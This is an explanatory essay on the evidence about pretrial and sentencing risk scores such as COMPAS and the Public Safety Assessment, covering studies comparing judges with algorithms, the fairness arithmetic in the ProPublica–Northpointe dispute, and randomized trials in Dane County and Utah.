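The Pretrial Justice Institute withdrew its support for risk scores on 7 February 2020. It had always opposed using them to decide who stays in jail, and it now also opposed using them to set conditions such as curfews or electronic monitoring. It argued that the tools learn from data shaped by racism in policing and the courts, and that using them deepens racial inequality. Some places that had adopted them released many more people, but many did not, and racial disparities persisted in both groups. The institute also admitted that it had been too focused on fighting money bail to listen properly to civil rights groups, which had objected about three years earlier.

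In a later report, *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessments*, the institute went further and argued that the tools don't accurately predict how released people will behave. Some researchers disagreed. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, which grew out of an open letter to the institute, answers the charges that the tools are inaccurate, racially biased and likely to increase detention. Both sides were arguing about race, accuracy and jail numbers, which reformers had also cited when promoting the tools.

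Voters and legislators have also differed on whether to use risk scores. The federal First Step Act of 2018 requires the prison system to score prisoners' risk of reoffending and makes some early-release credits depend on the score. In November 2020, California voters rejected a law that would have replaced money bail with risk assessments.

The older laws have lasted, including Kentucky's sentencing policy, which was still in effect in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *Commonwealth's sentencing policy*. Equivant has released a revised version of COMPAS and describes the original as a long-standing aid to decisions about supervision and treatment. Louisiana automatically bars some prisoners from parole based on their scores, which gives the scores far more power than Wisconsin's court allowed.

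### What persuades readers now

The claim that courts adopted COMPAS because of hungry judges probably comes from confusing the reasons for adopting the tools with the arguments people now make for them. Chatziathanasiou writes that authors invoke the hungry judge effect "to motivate their use". He is describing the literature on AI in law, but a reader could easily take this as an explanation of why courts bought the software.

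That literature came after the tools. When Doleac wrote her essay in 2017, many courts already had risk scores, and *Machine Bias* had put the scores' defenders under pressure the year before. The hungry judge study gave them a vivid answer to the charge of bias, and people who want AI to do much more than COMPAS does have since found it useful too.

The documents show only the reasons people gave publicly. Legislators in New Jersey and other states that adopted risk scores later may have read about the Israeli judges and voted with them in mind, but Virginia and Kentucky adopted the scores too early for that.

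Courts and legislatures based their case for risk scores on the claims that statistics predict reoffending better than judges do and that using the scores leads to fewer prisoners, lower costs and less crime. That case would therefore be no weaker if the hungry judge effect turned out to be zero.

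## The case from comparing judges' predictions with statistical ones

The claim that statistics predict reoffending better than judges do comes from research that began more than half a century before the hungry judge study. Psychologists first compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, and economists later made a similar comparison for bail judges.

### Experts against formulas

In 1954, Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of using information about a person to make a forecast. In the clinical method, an expert studies the file, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and makes a judgment. In the mechanical method, someone puts the facts into a fixed equation and accepts the result. Grove and Meehl later drew on 136 studies of many kinds of outcome in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical,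 Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, and found the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior" to the clinical one.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 paper by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, but the formula still had some advantage because it is cheap to run.

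A simple framework helps explain why an equation can keep up with a trained expert. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, write the two predictions roughly like this:

tool's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

X stands for the recorded facts, such as age and previous convictions. U is what the judge can see but the record omits, such as remorse. The last term, ε, is noise from irrelevant cues, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's tiredness. Judges have more information than the tool, but they can also go wrong in more ways, including by weighing the same facts differently from one case to the next. Meehl's findings suggest that noise and inconsistent weighing usually reduce experts' accuracy at least as much as the extra information improves it.

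Meehl recognised that extra information can be decisive. If a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. But experts tend to see such exceptions in too many cases.

None of this measures how well judges forecast missed court dates, and the tools courts use are not especially strong predictors. One review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who will reoffend than to one who won't. The tools clearly do better than random guessing, which would get 0.5, but they put roughly three in ten such pairs in the wrong order.

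### Judges who disagree with one another

Formulas also have the advantage of consistency. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein wrote *Noise* (2021) about how much inconsistency costs. They rely on a standard identity for the average squared error of a set of forecasts:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Suppose several judges estimate the chance that a defendant will miss court. Their estimates are 10 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so their average squared error is 100 + 225 = 325. A formula whose estimates are always 12 points too high is more biased, but its average squared error is 144, less than half the judges'. This measure treats overestimates and underestimates of risk as equally bad, but a court may not, since the first can lead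 it to jail a harmless person and the second to release a dangerous one.

Kahneman and his co-authors distinguish level noise, when some judges are harsher overall than others, from pattern noise, when judges are harsh about different things. Occasion noise is variation within one judge from one day or hour to another, and the hungry judge effect would be an example. The differences in release rates between American arraignment judges were larger than the effect of the hour, and they are mostly level noise.

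Recent evidence of pattern noise comes from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* analyses 22,361 bail decisions that 21 magistrates made between 2020 and 2025. In each case, the magistrate either allowed a personal bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying, or required a secured bond. The researchers fitted a short decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, to each magistrate's rulings. Age mattered for all 21 magistrates and the number of previous warrants for 19, but the trees otherwise differed a good deal. Two magistrates' models predicted opposite rulings for 94 per cent of defendants aged 24 or younger.

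The researchers also compared pairs of similar cases. Pairs decided by the same magistrate had the same outcome 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for pairs decided by different magistrates. A coin toss is probably the wrong benchmark for the second figure, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of all the cases, and two magistrates who each refused at that rate would reach the same outcome in about 71 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. The matched pairs are therefore unlikely to be a typical sample. The gap between 76 and 55 per cent is more informative than the comparison with random guessing.

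The 76 per cent may make the magistrates look better than they were, because the researchers had already removed the cases that no good decision tree could predict, about 18 per cent of the total. Removing them also makes the remaining rulings look more rule-like than they were. The researchers read 100 of the removed cases and traced every one to a clerical error, offences in other counties, or details missing from the database. For example, a formula using only the database would have treated two men alike because they faced the same class of family assault charge and had similar recorded features. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the magistrate allowed him a personal bond. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child, and he did not get one.

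The Texas data don't include what defendants did after release, so they can't show which magistrates predicted well. A risk score might reduce the variation between magistrates, but so might a published rule for common cases. The researchers suggest shared guidelines and training, and do not propose replacing judges.

### An algorithm against New York's bail judges

Researchers who want to show that a tool predicts better than judges face the selective labels problem: they can see what happened only to the defendants whom judges released. Judges may have jailed the others partly for reasons the record leaves out, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If so, jailed defendants would be riskier than released ones with the same record, and a study that assumed the two groups would behave alike would count some of the algorithm's bad release decisions as good ones.

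Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial solution in New York City. Cases there went to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more defendants than others. An invented example shows how this helps:

1. A lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 defendants. Because chance decides who goes to whom, the two groups are alike.
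2. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, and 18 of them miss court.
3. The strict judge releases 80, and 15 of them miss court. She has jailed ten more people and prevented three missed dates.
4. The algorithm takes the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and picks the ten it considers riskiest. The judge released all ten, so the records show that, say, six of them missed court.
5. If the algorithm had jailed those ten, 80 defendants would have gone free and 12 would have missed court, compared with the strict judge's 15.

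Decisions based on the algorithm jail as many people as the strict judge does and prevent twice as many missed court dates. This comparison doesn't require guessing how a jailed person would have behaved.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that combined many small decision trees. Strict judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than only the next-riskiest. Judges also put too much weight on the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. Even an algorithm trained only to imitate the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did, probably because it applied their habits more consistently, an explanation that fits the argument about noise.

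According to the projections, the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. It could have done either while narrowing racial disparities. "Crime" in these figures mainly means missing court.

These projections go beyond the comparison in the example, because the algorithm would have released some people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues tried several assumptions about how much riskier those people were than their records suggested. That is better than relying on one assumption, but as *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out, every method of filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. The part of the result based on defendants whom lenient judges released is therefore much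 better supported than the 41.9 per cent figure.

The study is also weak evidence for the tools courts use, because Kleinberg and colleagues built their algorithm for research, while COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment are simpler weighted sums. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning tool in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They add that the evidence is mixed on whether such methods predict crime better than simple formulas, perhaps because a criminal record contains few facts for a complex method to exploit.

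#### Mistakes or different priorities

A judge can correctly predict that a defendant will miss court and still release her. The judge might think that a mother would lose her home if she were jailed, and consider that worse than a missed hearing. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem. It affects bail less than sentencing, where judges also have to punish and deter. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm's gains remained when they allowed for judges who cared about defendants' jobs or marriages.

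Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, takes a more general approach, testing roughly whether any reasonable set of priorities could explain a judge's rulings. Suppose a judge jails most defendants with an old conviction, although other judges' releases show that at most 15 per cent of such people miss court. She releases most defendants with a pending charge, of whom 40 per cent miss court. If the old conviction and the pending charge matter to her only as signs of risk, no level of strictness can explain both habits, so she must be misjudging the risk. The conclusion depends on that assumption, which a researcher has to defend for every fact used this way.

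Using the same New York data, Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Because this is a minimum, it doesn't show that the other judges predict well, but it is also far from showing that most predict badly. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, letting an algorithm take over only the decisions in which judges made such mistakes did better than the status quo. When the algorithm took over every decision, the result depended on the relative weight given to jailing people and preventing misconduct. This supports a narrower use of algorithms than the 2018 projections might suggest.

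### Untrained people and COMPAS

Also in 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid challenged the idea that COMPAS adds much to ordinary judgment. They recruited 400 people online, showed each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, the participants were right 62 per cent of the time on average, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that a formula with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was about as accurate as COMPAS.

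In 2020, Lin and colleagues pointed out that Dressel and Farid's participants had learned after every case whether their prediction was right, so they could adjust their later predictions. Judges rarely get such feedback, and never within seconds. When Lin's team and another group ran similar experiments without immediate feedback, people did considerably worse.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the descriptions contained only relevant facts, arranged the same way each time. Judges have a harder task because they have to find those facts among police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments. But they also have training and information that online volunteers lack, so the experiments can't show how accurate real judges are.

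Dressel and Farid's result weakens the case for COMPAS more than the case for formulas in general. If age and previous convictions predict reoffending as well as a commercial questionnaire does, a court could instead use a short formula that every defendant can check.

Accuracy figures are easy to misread because accuracy depends on how common the outcome is. If 5 per cent of a group reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody will is right 95 per cent of the time, even though it identifies none of the people who do.

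### Racial discrimination by bail judges

In New York City, judges' release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. Some of that gap could have come from differences in the risk of missing court or being rearrested. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimated that about two-thirds of it came from the judges' decisions rather than differences in risk.

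To separate the two, they needed to know what share of white and of Black defendants would have got into trouble if judges had released everyone. No judge did, so they looked at how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges and extended the trend. For example, if 20 per cent of released defendants got into trouble under judges who released 70 per cent, 22 per cent under those who released 80 per cent, and 24 per cent under those who released 90 per cent, the figure for releasing everyone would be about 26 per cent. They made a separate estimate for each race and used the two estimates to compare how often judges released white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way.

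In Arnold and colleagues' most conservative estimate, 4.2 of the 6.8 points remained. Adjusting for criminal history and type of crime reduced the 4.2 points by only 0.7, and they found the pattern in 87 per cent of judges. The pattern came partly from racial bias and partly from statistical discrimination, in which a judge who can't tell how risky an individual is relies on the average for the group.

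The method doesn't require a theory of how judges decide, but the extended trend is still an estimate about people whom no judge released. The measure of misconduct also includes rearrest, which depends on where the police look. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge this and say they measure only what judges add to any discrimination earlier in the process.

The study makes a strong case that judges discriminate, but it does not test whether a risk score would discriminate less. Arnold and colleagues instead simulated release quotas by race. Applying quotas to the most discriminatory judges reduced average discrimination by 36 per cent, and applying them to all judges almost eliminated it. Such quotas would face legal challenges.

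### Why ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right

The dispute over race and COMPAS began with data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's 2016 article *Machine Bias* reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45 per cent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with about 23 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe answered that a given rating meant about the same thing for everyone, because Black and white defendants with high ratings reoffended at similar rates. Both claims were largely correct.

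The reason is arithmetic. In a hypothetical example, a tool flags some people as high risk in two groups of 1,000 each. Half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Chance that a flagged person reoffends | 60% | 60% |
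| Share of reoffenders the tool flags | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders the tool flags | 40% | 10% |

The tool passes Northpointe's test, since a flag means a 60 per cent chance of reoffending in both groups. It fails ProPublica's, because a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a flag as a harmless person in group B. The general formula is:

false-positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × s

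Here p is the group's reoffending rate, v is the chance that a flagged person reoffends, and s is the share of reoffenders the tool flags. If v and s are the same for both groups but p differs, the false-positive rates must differ too.

There are two ways to make the tool flag the same share of harmless people in both groups, and both create a new inequality. The tool could flag 40 per cent of the harmless people in group B, or 320 people. Flagged people in group B would then have a 27 per cent chance of reoffending, compared with 60 per cent in group A. Or the tool could flag only 10 per cent of the harmless people in group A while keeping a flagged person's chance of reoffending at 60 per cent. It would then catch just 75 of the 500 reoffenders in group A, or 15 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in group B. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool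 makes no mistakes. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a version of this result, and a team led by Kleinberg proved a related one.

The same arithmetic applies to judges. Arnold and colleagues measured discrimination much as ProPublica did, by comparing people who would have behaved the same way. By that standard, the tool in the table discriminates against group A, even though its flags mean the same thing for everyone. A defender of risk scores therefore can't use the New York findings against judges and then rely only on Northpointe's test to clear COMPAS. A fair comparison would apply the same measure to the judges and the tool.

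#### What an arrest measures

Northpointe's test also depends on what counts as reoffending. Most studies use a new arrest or conviction, and many crimes lead to neither. Suppose two people in different neighbourhoods sell drugs equally often, but police catch one in five sellers in the first neighbourhood and one in ten in the second. The first person is twice as likely to be caught, so a tool trained on arrests will score him as twice as risky. People flagged as high risk could then have the same chance of arrest in both neighbourhoods but different chances of committing a crime.

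Heavier policing can also distort the information that goes into a score. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) models two groups that commit violent offences at the same rate. Members of the more heavily policed group collect more recorded risk factors, such as earlier arrests, even if they will not offend again. A tool that counts those factors produces more false alarms in that group, and changing the cut-off can't raise the best achievable accuracy for that group to the level of the other. The model is deliberately simple, and the gap may be smaller if reoffenders in the heavily policed group also have longer records.

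This objection weakens the case for tools that predict rearrest more than for tools that predict missed court dates, because courts record missed dates whoever the defendant is. It also applies to judges' predictions, since judges read the same arrest records. One review of 11 studies found that pretrial tools predicted about equally well for different racial groups, although three studies found worse results for defendants of colour. Most of this research uses a test like Northpointe's, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

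### How often a violence flag is right

When an outcome is rare, even a fairly good tool is usually wrong about the people it flags. In most American jurisdictions, between 2 and 5 per cent of released defendants are rearrested for a violent felony before trial. Pollanen measures a tool by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely it is to flag someone who will be rearrested than someone who won't. He estimates that current tools have ratios between about 2 and 6.

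Take 1,000 released defendants, of whom 30 will be rearrested for violence. A tool that flags those 30 at four times the rate of the others might flag half of them and an eighth of the other 970. That makes 15 correct flags and about 121 wrong ones, so a flag is right about 11 per cent of the time. A court would have to jail about nine flagged people to prevent one violent rearrest. For flags to be right half the time, the ratio between the two rates would have to be about 32 instead of 4. Recalibrating the scores, which means adjusting them so that the stated probabilities match what happens, would bring the tool's stated probability closer to 11 per cent but could not make its flags right more often.

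Pollanen uses 50 per cent as a benchmark because it resembles the legal standard of "more likely than not", but bail law sets no such figure, and some people would accept a lower one to prevent a murder. His limit also applies to judges. A judge can do better only if what she sees in court separates dangerous people from harmless ones far more sharply than the record does. The problem is much smaller for rearrest of any kind, because 20 to 30 per cent of defendants are rearrested. A tool's success at predicting arrests in general is therefore poor evidence that it can identify violent people.

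Comparisons between judges and the tools that courts actually use have had mixed results. In 2024, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac published a study of Virginia's sentencing tool that simulated what would happen if judges always followed its recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison or jail, but reoffending would have risen slightly. Virginia's legislature had asked for roughly this tradeoff. The simulation assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so it does not solve the selective labels problem.

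The Public Safety Assessment did worse against judges. In the trial behind *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the tool's recommendation tended to be harsher than the judge's decision when the two disagreed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in the 2025 version of the analysis, the tool misclassified more defendants than judges working without it. It also produced more false alarms, so it would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without bail.

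## Whether judges decide better when they see a score

PBS Wisconsin describes a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a risk score may have changed the decision. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases, one involving a fight with his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail. The court official thought it was "a close call", decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", and released him without payment.

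Scores don't always improve judges' decisions. Judges may ignore them or follow them in the wrong cases, and sometimes the judge's choice makes little difference to what the defendant does next.

### Judges who went back to their old habits

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, and by more among those the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," said Megan Stevenson, the law professor who studied the reform.

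Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* used records of more than a million criminal cases. It found that the law changed the kind of bail judges set much more than it changed how many people were released, probably because many defendants would have paid their bail anyway. Missed court dates and new arrests rose. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for differences in regional trends.

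In Virginia, judges clearly noticed the score. People who score one point above the tool's cut-off for an alternative to prison are nearly identical to those one point below it, so any jump in imprisonment at the cut-off is probably due to the tool's recommendation. In an early version of the study, Doleac (2019) reported that scoring just above the cut-off raised the chance of imprisonment by 6 to 7 percentage points.

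Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. A recommendation can lead judges to imprison more people who score above the cutoff and fewer who score below it, leaving the total about the same. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status and employment predicted when judges would be more lenient than the tool recommended, and that Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than it implied.

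Judges' departures from the tool's recommendations are easier to defend when they are based on age than when they are based on race. Virginia's tool counts youth as a risk, and a judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old may accept the forecast but think that young people are less to blame. Following the tool strictly would have lengthened young defendants' sentences relative to everyone else's. Race is not a legitimate reason to depart from a recommendation, and here the judges' discretion seems to have done harm. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that Virginia's judges relied on the tool less as time went on.

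### A recommendation as cover

Kentucky's judges could see risk scores before the 2011 law. The state had used pretrial scoring since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. From June 2011, judges also received a recommendation for leniency if the defendant's score was low or moderate, which then meant 13 points or fewer out of 24. Because judges received the recommendation for defendants with 13 points but not for those with 14, researchers can separate its effect from that of the score.

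Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30 to 40 per cent more likely in marginal cases. A 40 per cent chance of lenient bail, for example, would rise to between 52 and 56 per cent. The judges had learned nothing new about these defendants. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges, who can point out that they followed official advice if a released defendant commits a crime.

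McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) make a similar point with a mathematical model in which a recommendation becomes a default that people are reluctant to overrule. For example, a judge might hesitate to release someone with a high-risk label.

Evidence from elections fits this explanation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and that they went back to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed. Presumably the judges followed the algorithm more because they had more to lose from a release that went wrong, not because they briefly trusted it more.

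In an earlier version of the paper, Albright reported that Kentucky's recommendations also unintentionally widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed them more than others. This can happen even if every judge treats the two races alike. Suppose two counties each have 100 low-risk defendants, and judges in both release half of them without bail. The first county has 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and the second has the reverse. If only the first county's judges follow the new recommendations, and their release rate rises to 70 per cent, the overall rate goes from 50 per cent for both races to 66 per cent for white defendants and 54 per cent for Black defendants.

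This doesn't necessarily contradict Stevenson's finding that racial disparities in detention did not change. She measured who stayed in jail, while Albright looked at the type of bail among people with the same score. Both results suggest that differences between places explain much of what happened in Kentucky.

### Who is right when a judge overrules the tool

Judges often overrule algorithms, which might be good because a judge may know something no score includes, such as that a defendant has just threatened a witness. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether bail judges use their discretion well.

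Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or face a new arrest. If the algorithm's 70 lowest-risk defendants would have produced only 12 such cases, the judge's overrides have made outcomes worse. The algorithm's 70 include some people the judge jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. They relied on the random assignment of cases to judges, as Kleinberg's team had in New York.

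By this measure, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, and their decisions were also fairer.

Angelova and colleagues concluded that the better judges were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were significantly less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave. This part of the evidence is thin because the study included only 62 judges, about six of them in the better group.

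If the result holds elsewhere, requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would improve most judges' decisions but make the best judges' decisions worse. A court could instead restrict overrides only for judges with a record of using them badly, but it would first have to collect that record, and many judges would resent it.

The study is the best evidence that courts lose accuracy by letting judges overrule a score. It does not show that seeing a score helps judges decide better than they would without one. To show that, researchers need a comparison group of judges who didn't see the score.

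### The trial in Dane County

Dane County had such a group. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioners who hold first hearings there received the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen half of cases. They decided whether to release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or to require cash bail.

The design gets around much of the selective labels problem. An official can make two kinds of error, which are to release someone without bail who is then arrested, or to require bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But because chance decides which cases come with a score, the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble. In an invented example with 1,000 defendants in each group:

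| | Without the score | With the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released without bail | 750 | 760 |
| Released and arrested again | 150 | 145 |
| Released and not arrested again | 600 | 615 |

The officials who see the score make five fewer errors of the first kind. They also release 15 more people who stay out of trouble, so they must have required bail from 15 fewer such people, which makes 20 fewer errors in total. The researchers never learn how many errors either group made, but judging the score requires only the difference, which they do learn.

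The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so the researchers can only estimate a range for its performance. In the interim data, officials and the tool agreed in 659 of the 943 hearings without a score. In 195 others, the tool would have required bail but the official released the defendant, so the records show what happened next. In the remaining 89, the official set bail for someone the tool would have released, and nobody knows how that person would have behaved without bail. The researchers calculate the tool's best and worst possible results for such cases, and can narrow the range by using the other half of the trial, where officials less often set bail when the tool would not have.

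#### What happened to the decisions

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (*PNAS*, September 2025) reports that officials agreed with the tool in 70 per cent of hearings when they couldn't see its recommendation and in about 75 per cent when they could. Seeing it did not detectably change their error rate, and they were no better at choosing when to overrule the tool. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the score made officials more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but little effect overall.

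The tool on its own made more errors than the officials partly because it was stricter, so its error rate is weak evidence of how well it ranked defendants. In hearings where officials saw no score, the tool recommended cash bail 36 per cent of the time, while the officials set it 25 per cent of the time. Only a quarter of defendants were arrested again. If both kinds of error count equally, requiring bail for someone with a 40 per cent chance of a new arrest is more likely to be an error than releasing him. A stricter rule will therefore usually make more errors, even if it ranks people well. The county could have made the recommendations more lenient by changing the matrix that turns scores into advice.

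How much each error matters is a value judgement. For new arrests of any kind, the officials alone were clearly preferable if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in an arrest. Below that, the results were inconclusive. For violent arrests, the longer preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* puts the threshold at 0.35, so the officials were preferable even if a release that ends in a violent arrest is nearly three times as bad as unnecessary bail. The researchers tested weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool was clearly preferable.

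They also asked Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024, to decide the same cases from the same facts. It was also harsher than the officials. This is weak evidence about what AI can do now, because current models are far stronger and the researchers gave Llama 3 no records of past outcomes to learn from. But a better model would still have only a dozen facts about each defendant.

The researchers calculated that officials should see the score only when the defendant had fairly high scores for missing court and being arrested again, plus a violence flag. Even then, the gain was about one fewer error per 100 cases.

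#### Why nothing else changed

The *PNAS* analysis used about 40 per cent of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results and reports that the score moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new arrests, 45 per cent got a signature bond when officials saw the score, and 58 per cent when they didn't. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

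But the rate of new arrests was practically the same in the two halves, at 28 per cent with the score and 27 per cent without. Missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly either. Griffin and colleagues write that the tool did no harm but "failed to achieve hoped-for improvements".

They offer two explanations but are certain of neither. One is that the tool predicted risk poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. Selective labels may account for some of this, because officials may have kept the riskiest high scorers in jail. The other is that bail itself has little effect. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would miss court or commit a crime if released on a signature bond but not if given a low cash bail.

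If that estimate is right, the trial was far too small to detect the score's effect on crime. Suppose the score changes the decision for six in every 100 defendants, and one in 20 of those responds to bail. The score then prevents at most 0.3 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants. Even a perfect forecast would have reduced crime little more, because the bail decision had so little effect on misconduct.

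A score could still have reduced jailing. If bail rarely prevents misconduct, a court can require it of fewer people with little harm to public safety. But a tool stricter than the officials was unlikely to lead them to require bail less often.

In a December 2019 memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that Dane County would supply the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final report.

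### The same tool and harsher judges in Utah

The same research group ran a similar trial in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first-arrest cases from that trial. Utah's judges make the first decision about bail from paper files, without a hearing. They see the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal record they choose to look up, and in half of cases the Public Safety Assessment. The table gives figures for both trials, calculated from the published counts.

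| | Dane County | Utah |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool advises against release without bail | 36% | 34% |
| Officials refuse release without bail, no score | 25% | 82% |
| Officials refuse release without bail, with score | 26% | 76% |
| Officials agree with the tool, no score | 70% | 42% |
| Officials agree with the tool, with score | 75% | 48% |

The tool was about equally strict in both places, but the officials were not, so its advice was harsh by Dane County's standards and very lenient by Utah's. In both places, seeing the score brought officials about 6 points closer to the tool. In Utah this meant more people were released without bail, although judges who saw the score still required bail from most of the people the tool recommended releasing.

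So whether a score will reduce jailing depends on how strict a court's judges already are, as well as on the tool. Where judges demand bail from four in five defendants, even a mediocre tool may help if it persuades them to demand it less often, but a simple rule of releasing low-level defendants might help too.

Imai and colleagues use the Utah data to argue that courts have been asking for the wrong kind of prediction. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if the judge releases him without bail. It doesn't estimate whether bail would change that. They divide defendants into four groups:

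- Some will stay out of trouble either way.
- Some will reoffend if released without bail, but not if the judge sets it.
- Some will reoffend whatever the judge does.
- Some will reoffend only if the judge sets bail, perhaps because a few weeks in jail cost them a job.

Risk scores are high for both the second and third groups, but bail helps only with the second. They are low for both the first and fourth, though bail is pointless for the first and harmful for the fourth. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which would account for what happens under each possible decision and how bad a court considers each kind of mistake.

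Nobody can see which group a particular defendant belongs to, because he gets only one decision. The researchers can estimate averages in Utah because they have everything the judges saw, including the officer's statement, and can compare defendants with similar files whom judges treated differently. The comparison would be less reliable in courts with live hearings, where judges also see the defendant. The paper doesn't give courts a finished triage tool.

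### Warnings, feedback and laboratory studies

In 2021, Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the written warnings that Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires with COMPAS scores. They recruited 878 Americans with jury experience, who judged 50 past cases. The warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely each defendant was to reoffend, and how confident they felt, but not whether they granted bail. The warnings also didn't make participants better at identifying who had gone on to reoffend. When people were given feedback and paid for correct answers, adding stronger graphical warnings did make them follow the advice less, but mostly in cases where the advice was close to the truth.

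A judge who reads the same warnings every week may treat them differently than jurors do. But the result is what one would expect from warnings that apply equally to every score.

Other laboratory studies also find modest effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one in which people changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people who received the advice predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the algorithm. Neither study suggests that people defer blindly to a machine, and the review found little sign of over-reliance in courts. However, Albright's results show that judges can follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

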